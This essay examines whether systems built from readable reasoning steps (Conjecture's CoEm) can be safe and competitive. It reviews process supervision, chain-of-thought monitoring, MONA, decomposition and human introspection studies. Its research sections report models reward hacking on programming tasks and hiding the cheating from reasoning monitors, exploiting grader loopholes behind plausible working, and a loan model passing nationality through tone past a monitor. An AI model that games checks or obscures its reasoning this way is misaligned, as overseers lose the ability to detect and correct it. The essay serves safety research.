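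Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, networks that learn to predict a grader's verdict. One learned only from whether final answers were right, yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps (85%) more often than with the labels it learned from (77%). Checking the steps was probably easier for it than working out the answer. But in maths, a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer, so rewarding right answers also encourages right steps. Uesato and colleagues expect this to hold less well elsewhere. For example, if a company rewards an assistant for satisfying customers, the assistant may earn that reward by manipulating them.

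*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more data. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so ten steps at 95% each gave a score of about 60%. Another model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose the one with the highest score. Its choices were right on 78.2% of competition problems. On recent maths and science exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

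OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in maths. It also said that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Lightman and colleagues did not test that claim, because they trained only the reward model. They never rewarded the model that wrote the solutions for its steps, so the experiment could not show whether such rewards would change its writing.

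Better steps in maths are weak evidence of safety for other reasons too. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step rewards still concentrates on formal reasoning because graders can check the steps in a proof. When a model is operating a computer, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Process supervision then becomes a form of outcome supervision. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit flaws in the grader. A step can also be correct without contributing to the answer.

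### Penalising bad thoughts

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, while a second model read its chain of thought and lowered its reward for any sign of a plan to cheat. Cheating fell at first. With more training the model cheated again, but its reasoning no longer revealed it. A model can avoid such a penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning the plan, and only the second keeps the reward for cheating. Checking a model's reasoning for such plans therefore stops working as a measure of honesty once developers train on the results.

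*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) found the same sequence in a much smaller model, with about 7 billion weights. The model wrote programs that had to pass two visible tests, and a hidden third test checked whether they worked. When the reward included a monitor's assessment of its reasoning, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps. It then went back to cheating, and the monitor no longer detected it.

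On two other tasks, the reasoning became misleading even without a penalty. One was a set of maths problems whose grader also accepted any negative number. In the other, the model translated theorems into a formal language, but the grader checked only that the result was valid code, so a statement that just meant "true" would pass. The models were rewarded only for passing, and they wrote what looked like honest working before giving an answer that exploited the loophole. Anwar and colleagues had hinted at the negative-number loophole in the prompt, so the maths result shows that this can happen but not how often it would without a hint.

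The misleading reasoning remained easy to read. A judge model gave every version of the training more than 3.9 out of 4 for legibility, including those in which the reasoning hid the cheating. On the maths problems, the judge's score for how completely the reasoning explained the answer rose from 2.1 to 3.3 when the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, although the monitor was catching less of the cheating. The fuller explanations may have hidden the cheating better.

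Developers can also train on reasoning text by accident, when a grader meant to judge answers receives the whole transcript. Some do it on purpose. DeepSeek trained R1 with a harmlessness grader that read the reasoning as well as the answer. Companies also filter fine-tuning examples, often for readability. If a filter removes examples in which a model admits to cheating but keeps those in which it cheats silently, the next model learns not to admit cheating.

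Avoiding both mistakes may still not be enough. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only the outputs produced obfuscated reasoning that carried over to unfamiliar tasks. It also describes an experiment by Haskins and colleagues, who trained a model on invented documents about the threat of shutdown and a monitor that reads reasoning. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and the training used no reward, but the model's reasoning became less open about its deception. Builders of a CoEm would therefore need to know what text its components were trained on as well as what developers had rewarded. Many developers of open-weight models don't say whether their graders saw the reasoning.

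### A hidden message between two readable steps

These experiments involve single models, not separate components that receive only each other's text. Google DeepMind tested components arranged in that way while studying a training method called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), and the results were worrying.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a model process loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewrite to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

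With ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewrites almost never triggered the monitor, but the decisions still depended on nationality. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but called the same finances a cause for concern when the researchers changed only the nationality to English. A reader could follow every sentence without noticing this signal. Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that nationality was affecting its decisions.

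Ordinary reinforcement learning causes this because it gives an early step credit for rewards that arrive later:

- **Ordinary training** maximises the reward for this step plus the expected rewards for all later steps.
- **MONA** maximises the reward for this step plus an overseer's approval, which is a judgement, made without seeing the results, of how useful the step will be.

Under MONA, a rewrite that helps the second step discriminate earns extra reward only if the overseer already thinks it is a better rewrite. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the model's decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality. Both methods had the same graders and step-by-step rewards. Stopping the later reward from influencing the earlier step therefore prevented the hidden message, which process supervision alone had not done.

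Two further results make it less likely that the monitor or a flaw in the setup caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so mentioning nationality earned the model a higher reward. It still hid the information, probably because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. In another run, they used MONA but based the approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model that received the rewrites, and the hidden message came back. The same problem could therefore arise when a builder freezes most components and adjusts only one according to the final results.

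#### What MONA gives up

In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that almost any program could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on proper tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured score but better programs. In both experiments, the performance lost with MONA came mostly from undesirable behaviour.

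That won't always be true. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2016 move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In a small simulated world, an agent pushes blocks into a hole in front of a camera. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera and score twice. But when the overseer's advice was poor, an agent had to look some way ahead to do the task well.

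MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single step. A model can write a program that contains the expected test answers instead of calculating them, or flatter a user in one reply. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, so they don't show how much performance would drop over a long chain of steps.

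This method suits a CoEm well because its builders already want small steps that people can judge and don't want strategies that nobody understands. The drawback in the AlphaGo example matters much less to a company trying to stay within human ability than to one trying to exceed it.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

A different approach is to train the reasoning text to be more useful to its readers. Anwar and colleagues base their method on mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model accepts half of a group of similar job applicants. Before reading the model's reasoning, an observer is as uncertain about each decision as about a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. The reasoning carries one bit of information about each decision if it lets the observer predict them all, and none if the model writes the same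 sensible remarks whatever it decides.

To estimate this during training, the software has the model write a group of chains of thought and answers to the same question, 16 in this study. It then compares how probable the model finds an answer after its own chain with how probable it finds that answer on average after all the chains:

reward = log (probability after its own chain / average probability after all the chains)

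If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, before an adjustment for the length of the answer. If both are 0.9, the reward is zero because the choice of chain made no difference. Nobody has to label misconduct, and training uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool.

With this reward added to the three tasks with loopholes, the model stopped cheating on the programming task and never started cheating on the maths problems. On the theorem task it cheated less but didn't stop. The reward had these effects even though the model still gained from fooling the monitor.

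In October 2026, the later study tested whether the method could also repair models that had already deteriorated. Anwar and colleagues used a version that concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises changes in which answers follow a given chain, to make it costly for a model to give ordinary words private meanings. They tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made worse:

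| How they degraded the model | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded shorter reasoning on science questions | Monitorability had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 | Regained 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the saving in length |
| Rewarded programs while training against a monitor | Cheated in 86% of answers, and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating | Cheated in 27%, and the monitor caught 37% |
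| Trained a customer-service model on documents about hiding product defects | Denied a defect in 56% of cases, and a monitor caught 40% of the denials | Denied a defect in 25%, and the monitor caught 93% |

The most impressive result was in customer service, where lies that the monitor missed fell from about 34% of cases to under 2%. Undetected cheating on the programming task fell from 85% of answers to about 17%, a big improvement but still far from safe. Much of that gain came from the model switching to honest solutions it could already produce, rather than from admitting when it cheated. On two other sets of questions, the model with shortened reasoning regained only 42% and 24% of what it had lost.

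The method also helped models that had not been degraded. Monitors became better at predicting whether a model's answer to a harmful request would be unsafe. Their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. The evidence that the reasoning influenced the answers more after training is weaker. On moral disputes from an internet forum, the share of reasoning chains with a passage that clearly shifted the answer went from only 15% to 18%, a difference well within the margin of error, and the chains became almost twice as long.

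#### Information that a reader cannot see

The method has a weakness that matters for systems made from components. It uses the model itself to measure how informative the model's text is, so a code that only the model can interpret would count as informative. In the loan experiment, the tone of each rewrite predicted the decision very well, so the mutual information between them was presumably high, and this reward would not have pushed the model to change its tone. The penalty on private meanings might not help either, because a favourable description ordinarily suggests that the loan should be approved. None of the three repaired models had the loan system's two-step structure.

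The earlier study also tested whether a model would exploit the reward when told about it. When the prompt explained that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of chains that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The researchers found this fairly reassuring, because a judge model flagged deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases and the estimated information did not rise much. But the model did change its text to suit the reward once told about it, and more capable models may infer the reward without being told.

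### Improvement without a special reward

Reasoning sometimes becomes easier to monitor when developers train only for correct answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* followed two small models through 800 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, using the same scoring method as OpenAI's monitorability tests. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps, when average gains ranged from 0.06 for training on science to 0.17 for training on following instructions. After that, scores fell by 0.04 with training on maths and did not rise with training on science.

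The gains depended on the training data and had little to do with how capable the models became. Instruction-following training helped most, even when it came last. Another 600 steps of it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64. But the same training might also increase controllability.

The study also found that as monitorability rose, the models drew more on the question and less on the reasoning when they answered. The reasoning may therefore have become a better description of how the models reached their answers without having more effect on those answers. That would help a monitor today, but it doesn't guarantee that the description will stay accurate after more training.

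### Whether the gains would survive, and what that means for the ban

Developers make models more capable by training them on harder problems and letting them reason for longer, but in the same study both choices reduced the benefit. One model's average score was 0.39 after training on easy maths problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, and letting it write up to twice as much lowered its score from 0.36 to 0.29. In the two large OpenAI runs that Guan and colleagues followed, monitorability held roughly steady after an early rise. So the decline isn't inevitable, but developers can't rely on capability training to preserve monitorability.

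Anwar and colleagues have not tested whether the repair survives further training or renewed pressure to fool a monitor. They applied it last and leave that question to future work. It probably would not survive a second round of shortening, since the first round caused the damage. A developer could repeat the repair before each release, apparently with little loss. After the repair, the model with shortened reasoning did at least as well on its tasks, though its reasoning regained about a fifth of the length it had lost. But the developer would need a way to check that the repair had worked, and could not rely on a monitor that the model had learned to fool.

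The evidence currently favours the ban for systems that rely on readable messages between components. The strongest evidence is the loan experiment, in which training on the final result created a hidden channel even though the system used separate steps and a readable message. The experiment was artificial and had an unusually strong incentive to discriminate, but real data often contain weaker shortcuts of the same kind, and the people checking the system usually don't know what they are. The case for the ban would be stronger if other researchers found hidden channels in longer systems, with weaker incentives and no planted shortcut.

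The ban doesn't have to cover all training. Under MONA, builders can keep improving each component as long as an overseer judges its output without seeing what later components do with it. They would need to enforce this strictly, because the frozen copy of the model was enough to bring the hidden message back.

To test whether the ban is necessary, researchers could train a system with many components on its final results, apply a repair such as the mutual-information method, and then resume training for performance. Outside testers would choose which facts to change in the inputs, such as an applicant's nationality or a supplier's name, and keep their choice from the builders during training. If decisions changed only when the readable messages included a reason for the change, and this held through several rounds of training, builders could reasonably train the whole system. If the hidden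 dependence on those facts returned after each round, they would have to keep the ban or stop treating the messages as an account of what the system does.

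## Systems built from readable steps and the capability they give up

Builders who keep the ban on training for final results must get performance from the system's structure. In return, they can enforce some properties that researchers can only look for in an ordinary model's chain of thought. The basic method is decomposition. The system splits a question into smaller ones, answers each in a fresh run of the model that receives only that sub-question, and combines the answers, ideally without any component seeing everything.

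### People who see only part of the problem

Ought first used people as the components of such a system to study factored cognition, the idea that a group can solve a complex intellectual problem by dividing it into pieces that someone can do without knowing what the whole is about. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a plan to automate the participants' work over time.

Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment in late 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in relay. Each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new to it. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. In one chain of 41 players, a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end because it was hard for anyone to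 find in ten minutes. One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and made most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The players were inexperienced and 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer, so the result is weak evidence of what a practised team could do.

Ought then turned from solving problems to checking arguments. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review, made a claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. If any step looked weak, the whole argument failed.

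Of the 49 arguments, 25 were for false claims. With the best settings for combining their judgements, the judges were right 69% of the time. They accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and other settings gave accuracy as low as 55%. Individual judges disagreed widely about the same step.

Many of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which made the claim look likely. Remarks scattered through the rest of the review showed that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation conveyed this, so the judge of that step had no way to know. A builder who withholds context from a component risks the same kind of error.

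By 2023, language models could do the components' work. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought built systems for its research assistant, Elicit. To identify a medical trial's placebo, a developer might start with two steps, finding the relevant passage and answering from it. The developer compares the outputs with known answers, checks a record of every model call to find the step that failed, and rewrites or subdivides that step. On new papers, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing placebos, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had stuck to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing papers.

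These gains were measured against simpler systems built from the same kind of model, and they required skilled labour and a supply of correct answers. The readable steps were useful in practice because the developer could tell whether the system had found the wrong passage or misread the right one. Models can still make errors when they combine the answers to separate steps. Reppert and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models got about 40% of compound questions wrong even when they had answered every part correctly.

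### What separate contexts do to a model's answers

Ought mainly measured accuracy. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether decomposition also makes the reasoning more faithful. They gave an Anthropic model 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether The Shins formed before Paramore. In the fully separated version, one call wrote the sub-questions, fresh calls answered them (1996 and 2004 in this example), and a final call received the original question and those answers. An intermediate version used the same question-and-answer format but in a single context.

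| | Ordinary chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column shows that an answer can depend more on the stated reasoning and still be influenced by something the reasoning leaves out. Putting the reasoning into questions and answers made the final answer depend on it three times as often, but the model also became more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion, which its reasoning never mentioned. Only answering the sub-questions in separate contexts reduced that influence, because those calls never saw the suggestion. The remaining loss of 9.2 points presumably came through the first and last calls, which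 still received the original question.

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with an ordinary chain of thought, which means 30% more wrong answers. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without the rest of the problem, the same trouble that Ought's judges had. When the user suggested a wrong answer, however, separate contexts were more accurate, at about 73% compared with about 65% for ordinary reasoning, after subtracting the losses in the table. A comparison on questions without misleading hints therefore overstates what a user gives up if the real inputs contain them, as emails and customer requests often do.

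This result is old and comes from a model of Claude 1.3's generation, tested on four sets of fairly short questions. A current model would probably write better sub-questions, but it might also gain more from seeing everything at once. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggested that further training in decomposition could close the gap. But if developers rewarded correct final answers in that training, they would recreate the conditions of the loan experiment, in which one step learned to pass a hidden message to the next.

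### Letting a program compute the answer

A builder can also have ordinary software do the calculation instead of the model. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and a deterministic solver (software that always gives the same output for the same input) runs the chain to get the answer. The solver works only from the chain, so the chain can't be a story the model made up after settling on an answer. Lyu and colleagues found that the method also improved accuracy.

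The solver's guarantee depends on the model formulating the problem correctly. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes another system of this type, whose reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Suppose a lease allows dogs except above the second floor, and the model leaves out the exception. The solver will reason correctly from what it was given and wrongly conclude that a tenant on the fifth floor may get a dog.

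This kind of mistake is at least easy to look for, because a reviewer can compare each line of the translation with a sentence of the original. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) describes a newer system that translates problems for four kinds of solver. In one example, "Every dumpus is not red" becomes a rule that if something is a dumpus, then it is not red. Each rule appears beside its English sentence, so checking one takes a few seconds.

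Translation is harder to check when it needs judgement. A system that assesses loans has to turn "trading has been uneven" into a number before a solver can use it, and a bias can affect that number without showing in the code. The model could also work out an answer silently and then write a program that produces it. A solver therefore makes only its own step faithful, and the same doubts remain about the model call before it. For tasks such as interpreting a film review, where nobody knows how to write down the rules, that call would make up most of the system.

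### How errors add up

Splitting a task into more steps gives the system more chances to go wrong. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 200 steps all succeed is under 2%. For 100 steps to all succeed 95% of the time, each must be about 99.95% reliable.

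Readable steps help here because a checker can examine each one before the system moves on. Suppose the checker catches a certain share of the wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and sends each rejected step back for a fresh attempt until it accepts one. With steps that are 98% reliable, the chance of getting through the whole chain is then:

| Checking | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 2% |
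| Catches half of the errors | 82% | 13% |
| Catches nine errors in ten | 96% | 67% |

If a checker catches nine in ten errors, the chain can be ten times as long with the same reliability. Catching them adds only about 2% to the number of attempts, though the checks also cost money. The gain depends on finding a checker that doesn't share the model's blind spots, because a second copy of the same model may well approve the first copy's mistakes.

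Without a checker, the system can run each step several times and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a system called MAKER. It keeps asking for answers to a step until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If a single attempt is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

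1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For *p* = 0.98 and *k* = 3, the vote is wrong about once in 118,000 steps, and with *k* = 5, about once in 280 million. But by the same formula, if the model is right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting with *k* = 3 lowers its accuracy to 23%.

MAKER was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and *k* = 3, the system made every move correctly.

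The errors were partly correlated. One step needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. When MAKER accepted very long or badly formatted responses, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding those responses reduced these double errors, since a very long response to a simple step usually means the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

MAKER's success also depended on the experimenters putting a correct strategy into every prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short ordinary program could solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to study how models carry out long sequences of steps. They also tried a version in which models divided up the problem themselves and voted on the divisions, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

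Meyerson and colleagues argue that the design would be safer as well as more reliable, because each call gets a narrow view of the task, small models can do most of the work, and separate calls have less opportunity to collude. These points are reasonable for a component that moves one disk. But voting can't correct an error that every copy shares. If a model slightly prefers one supplier for a reason it doesn't mention, ten copies will probably agree on that supplier, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Narrowing each component also doesn't guarantee that the assembled system is safe, because harmless abilities can combine into a harmful one, as in the earlier examples.

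### Where explicit structure wins

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found evidence that later steps are less reliable than earlier ones when a model works through everything in one long text. The calculation for 20 steps assumed that they are equally reliable. The researchers gave 12 models puzzles that involve putting a row of items into a target order by swapping neighbours, where any slip ruins the answer. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles needing 10 swaps, 34% of those needing 30, and fewer than 10% of those needing more than 50.

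Guo and colleagues suggest that the model gets worse at picking out the current state as the text grows. For GPT-4o, they fit an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by about 0.1 percentage points with each step. Under this fit, GPT-4o would get twenty steps right about 54% of the time, compared with 67% if the error rate stayed at 2%. Its success rate falls to 50% at about 22 steps, and the other models reach that point at between 19 and 31. If a user needs 95% reliability, GPT-4o's limit is just over two steps. They inferred the rising error rate from the overall decline in accuracy and did not measure the error at each step, so it is a plausible explanation that still needs confirmation.

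On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models scored 17% to 42% unaided. With access to an exact solver they scored 76% to 94%. Other remedies did little:

- Encouraging the model to reason for longer added about one percentage point.
- Telling the model how many swaps the puzzle needed added 4 to 7 points.
- Fine-tuning a small model on 5,000 ideal solutions added 0.9 points.

With the solver, the remaining failures occurred when the model copied the puzzle wrongly or misformatted the request. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern on 500 practical problems about locating software bugs, where Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 30% to 91% with a solver. They note that their solver never makes a mistake, so this is the largest improvement that handing over the work could bring. The finding also covers only tasks with one exactly correct state to track, so it gives no reason to expect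 the same decline in summarising a report or advising a patient.

MAKER's results fit this account. Each call starts with a clean context, so nothing accumulates to distract the model, and its error rate per step stayed about the same as the puzzles got bigger. Separate contexts may therefore improve performance on long, exact tasks but reduce accuracy on short questions that benefit from the full context.

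Neither finding gives a CoEm much advantage over competing designs. The solver worked for ordinary models with no special architecture, and a company that trains its agent end to end can also let it run code. A model that uses a tool can also decide when to call it and what to do with the output, while a structured design fixes these decisions in advance. The experiments show that exact software beats a model's written reasoning at exact work, but not that the fixed arrangement of readable steps around the software adds any further capability.

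### Whether hand-built structure can keep up

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the general argument against such designs in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power later overtook these programs. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat those that encoded human understanding of the game, and the same happened with general methods in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

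This history counts against Conjecture's plan more than against decomposition in general. Sutton's two winning methods are learning and search, and a structured system can use search, solvers or repeated votes to turn more computing power into better results, as MAKER does. Its designers also avoided giving the components humanlike roles, because they wanted to exploit the ways language models resemble machines. The most impressive long run by a structured system therefore comes from a design that copies human reasoning much less than a CoEm would.

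Leahy and Alfour argue that in most engineering, understanding limits what people can build. Programmers who keep adding features to code they don't understand eventually reach a point where every change breaks something, which Leahy and Alfour call software senescence. Developers of neural networks can get past that point by adding data. The roadmap presents this as the central danger of current AI, but it is also a good explanation of why a company that insists on understanding its system would fall behind one that doesn't.

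One reader of Conjecture's original proposal thought a CoEm would be harder to build than any other AGI, because it resembled what researchers had tried without success before deep learning. Another said the company should have started seven years earlier. A third replied that a public project had spent about seven years sequencing the human genome when a competitor started with a different technology and finished at about the same time. That example supports a late start only if the newcomer has a faster method, and Conjecture described its own method as the slower one.

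Structured systems call models that other developers have trained, so they improve whenever those models do. The downside is that their components then contain more hidden computation.

In 2023, Reppert and colleagues thought that systems built from steps were ahead because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected training on outcomes to "eventually crush" this approach unless somebody built the infrastructure to make it scale. They also expected decomposition to become more practical as models got more reliable at the individual steps. Both forecasts are sensible, and the results so far suggest they are compatible. Decomposition brought large gains where the model could not do the whole task, as with the placebos, but a loss where it could, as with the multiple-choice questions. For a builder who wants to compete on accuracy, decomposition is therefore useful for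 tasks at the edge of what current models can do alone, and those tasks change as models improve.

Neither of the two recent studies shows a structured system matching the best end-to-end agents on long tasks in 2026. MAKER completed a very long task, but every step was easy and the strategy was known. Guo and colleagues compared models with and without a solver, but did not include newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra. The harder case is work whose steps nobody can list at the start. When an investigator is finding out why a company's software has begun to lose orders, for example, the second day's work depends on what turned up on the first. A system could ask a model to create new steps as it goes, but then much of the important reasoning is in the choice of steps, so the design has to make that choice readable too. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems will be hard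 to divide into small pieces.

### Why the cost is part of the safety evidence

Measurements of the lost capability are patchy so far. OpenAI considers the monitorability tax small for smaller models that write more. MONA lost some performance, but most of it had come from undesirable behaviour. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model scored four points lower on ordinary questions when it used separate contexts. None of these measurements includes the wages of the people who design and repair the steps, which could be the largest expense for a CoEm.

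Ought's question about efficiency belongs in alignment research, as one participant in the discussion of the relay experiment explained. If dividing up the work makes a system uncompetitive, people will have strong incentives to build AI in some other way, which may be less safe.

Suppose a structured design prevents 90% of the accidents that an opaque system would cause, but only 5% of users adopt it. If all users are alike, total accidents fall by 4.5%. A weaker measure that cuts accidents by 30%, but has so few drawbacks that everyone adopts it, would prevent almost seven times as many. But the result depends on who adopts the structured design. If the 5% were the operators of power grids and hospital systems, it could be well worth having. If they were the most cautious companies, which would have had few accidents anyway, the reduction would be smaller than 4.5%.

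Liability could change which system is cheaper for a company. Suppose an opaque system has a 1 in 10,000 chance per job of causing $5 million of damage, and a structured one has a tenth of that chance. The expected damage per job is $500 for the opaque system and $50 for the structured one. If the structured system costs $300 more per job, it is the cheaper choice only for a company that has to pay for the damage. Readable steps also make it easier to establish who should pay. Leahy and Alfour give the example of a social network that lowers the popularity of an ethnic minority's posts. If a programmer had written this into the code, a court could find the line and the people who approved it, but when a neural network does the same thing, the company can blame the algorithm.

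Liability works less well for the disasters that most concern Conjecture. A company with $10 million in assets risks the same $10 million whether its system causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so its owners have little reason to pay for protection against the larger loss. Liability laws also face political opposition. Leahy and Alfour point to SB-1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for AI damage above $500 million. It failed after technology companies opposed it.

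For harms on that scale, a government would have to require the safer design before anyone ran the system. The rule would need to specify the restrictions that make the design safer, such as what each component may receive and whether developers may train the whole system on its final results. A rule that required only readable steps would be easy to satisfy, because an ordinary model can write a tidy list of steps for work it did some other way.

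## Human reasoning as a safety standard: evidence from psychology and human-imitating models

People also give tidy reasons for decisions they reached some other way. This matters for CoEm because Conjecture wants its systems to be as safe as people and to fail as people do. If people often can't say how they reach their conclusions, an accurate copy of human reasoning might not be much easier to oversee than a language model. A builder who claims to have made such a copy also has to show that it reasons as people do, not just that it gives the same answers.

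### Asking people why they chose

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

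In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

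People also cite influences that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, yet 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked to explain a response often work out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider might, without consulting any memory of how they decided. In one study, students said that certain passages in a story had increased its emotional impact, though the passages had made no difference. Other students, who had read the story without those passages, predicted almost exactly the same effects.

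Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge several weaknesses. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who said "Tide" because of the word pair may have said it partly because Tide was famous. But the errors also occur with serious choices. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments in which people were less likely to help someone who seemed to be having a seizure when more bystanders were present. The participants consistently denied that the other people had influenced them.

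These studies compare groups, so they can't show which individual shopper gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

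Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% including those they mentioned afterwards. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations could apply only to the face the participant had not chosen, such as citing dark hair after choosing a blonde woman. In a later experiment with tastes and smells, people noticed no more than half of the swaps even when the two flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

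An overseer who had only these explanations could not have told the true ones from the invented ones by how convincing they sounded.

### Choices that people can explain

People can describe how they made some decisions much more accurately than others. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices, each between two imaginary homes that differed in nine features, such as size and nearby traffic. Each person then stated how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers calculated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the stated weights.

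The average correlation between stated and actual weights (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 for choices between real films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the usual range in earlier research, so the results for homes were unusually high. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average prediction was only 0.44.

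Other people saw all the participants' choices and earned money for accurately guessing their weights, but they were less accurate than the participants themselves. This suggests that the participants had some direct knowledge of how they had decided and weren't just inferring their weights from their choices.

Participants knew less about their decision method, such as whether they added up all nine features or looked only at the most important one. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about introspection didn't predict who would be accurate. People's sense that they understand their own decisions is therefore poor evidence that they do.

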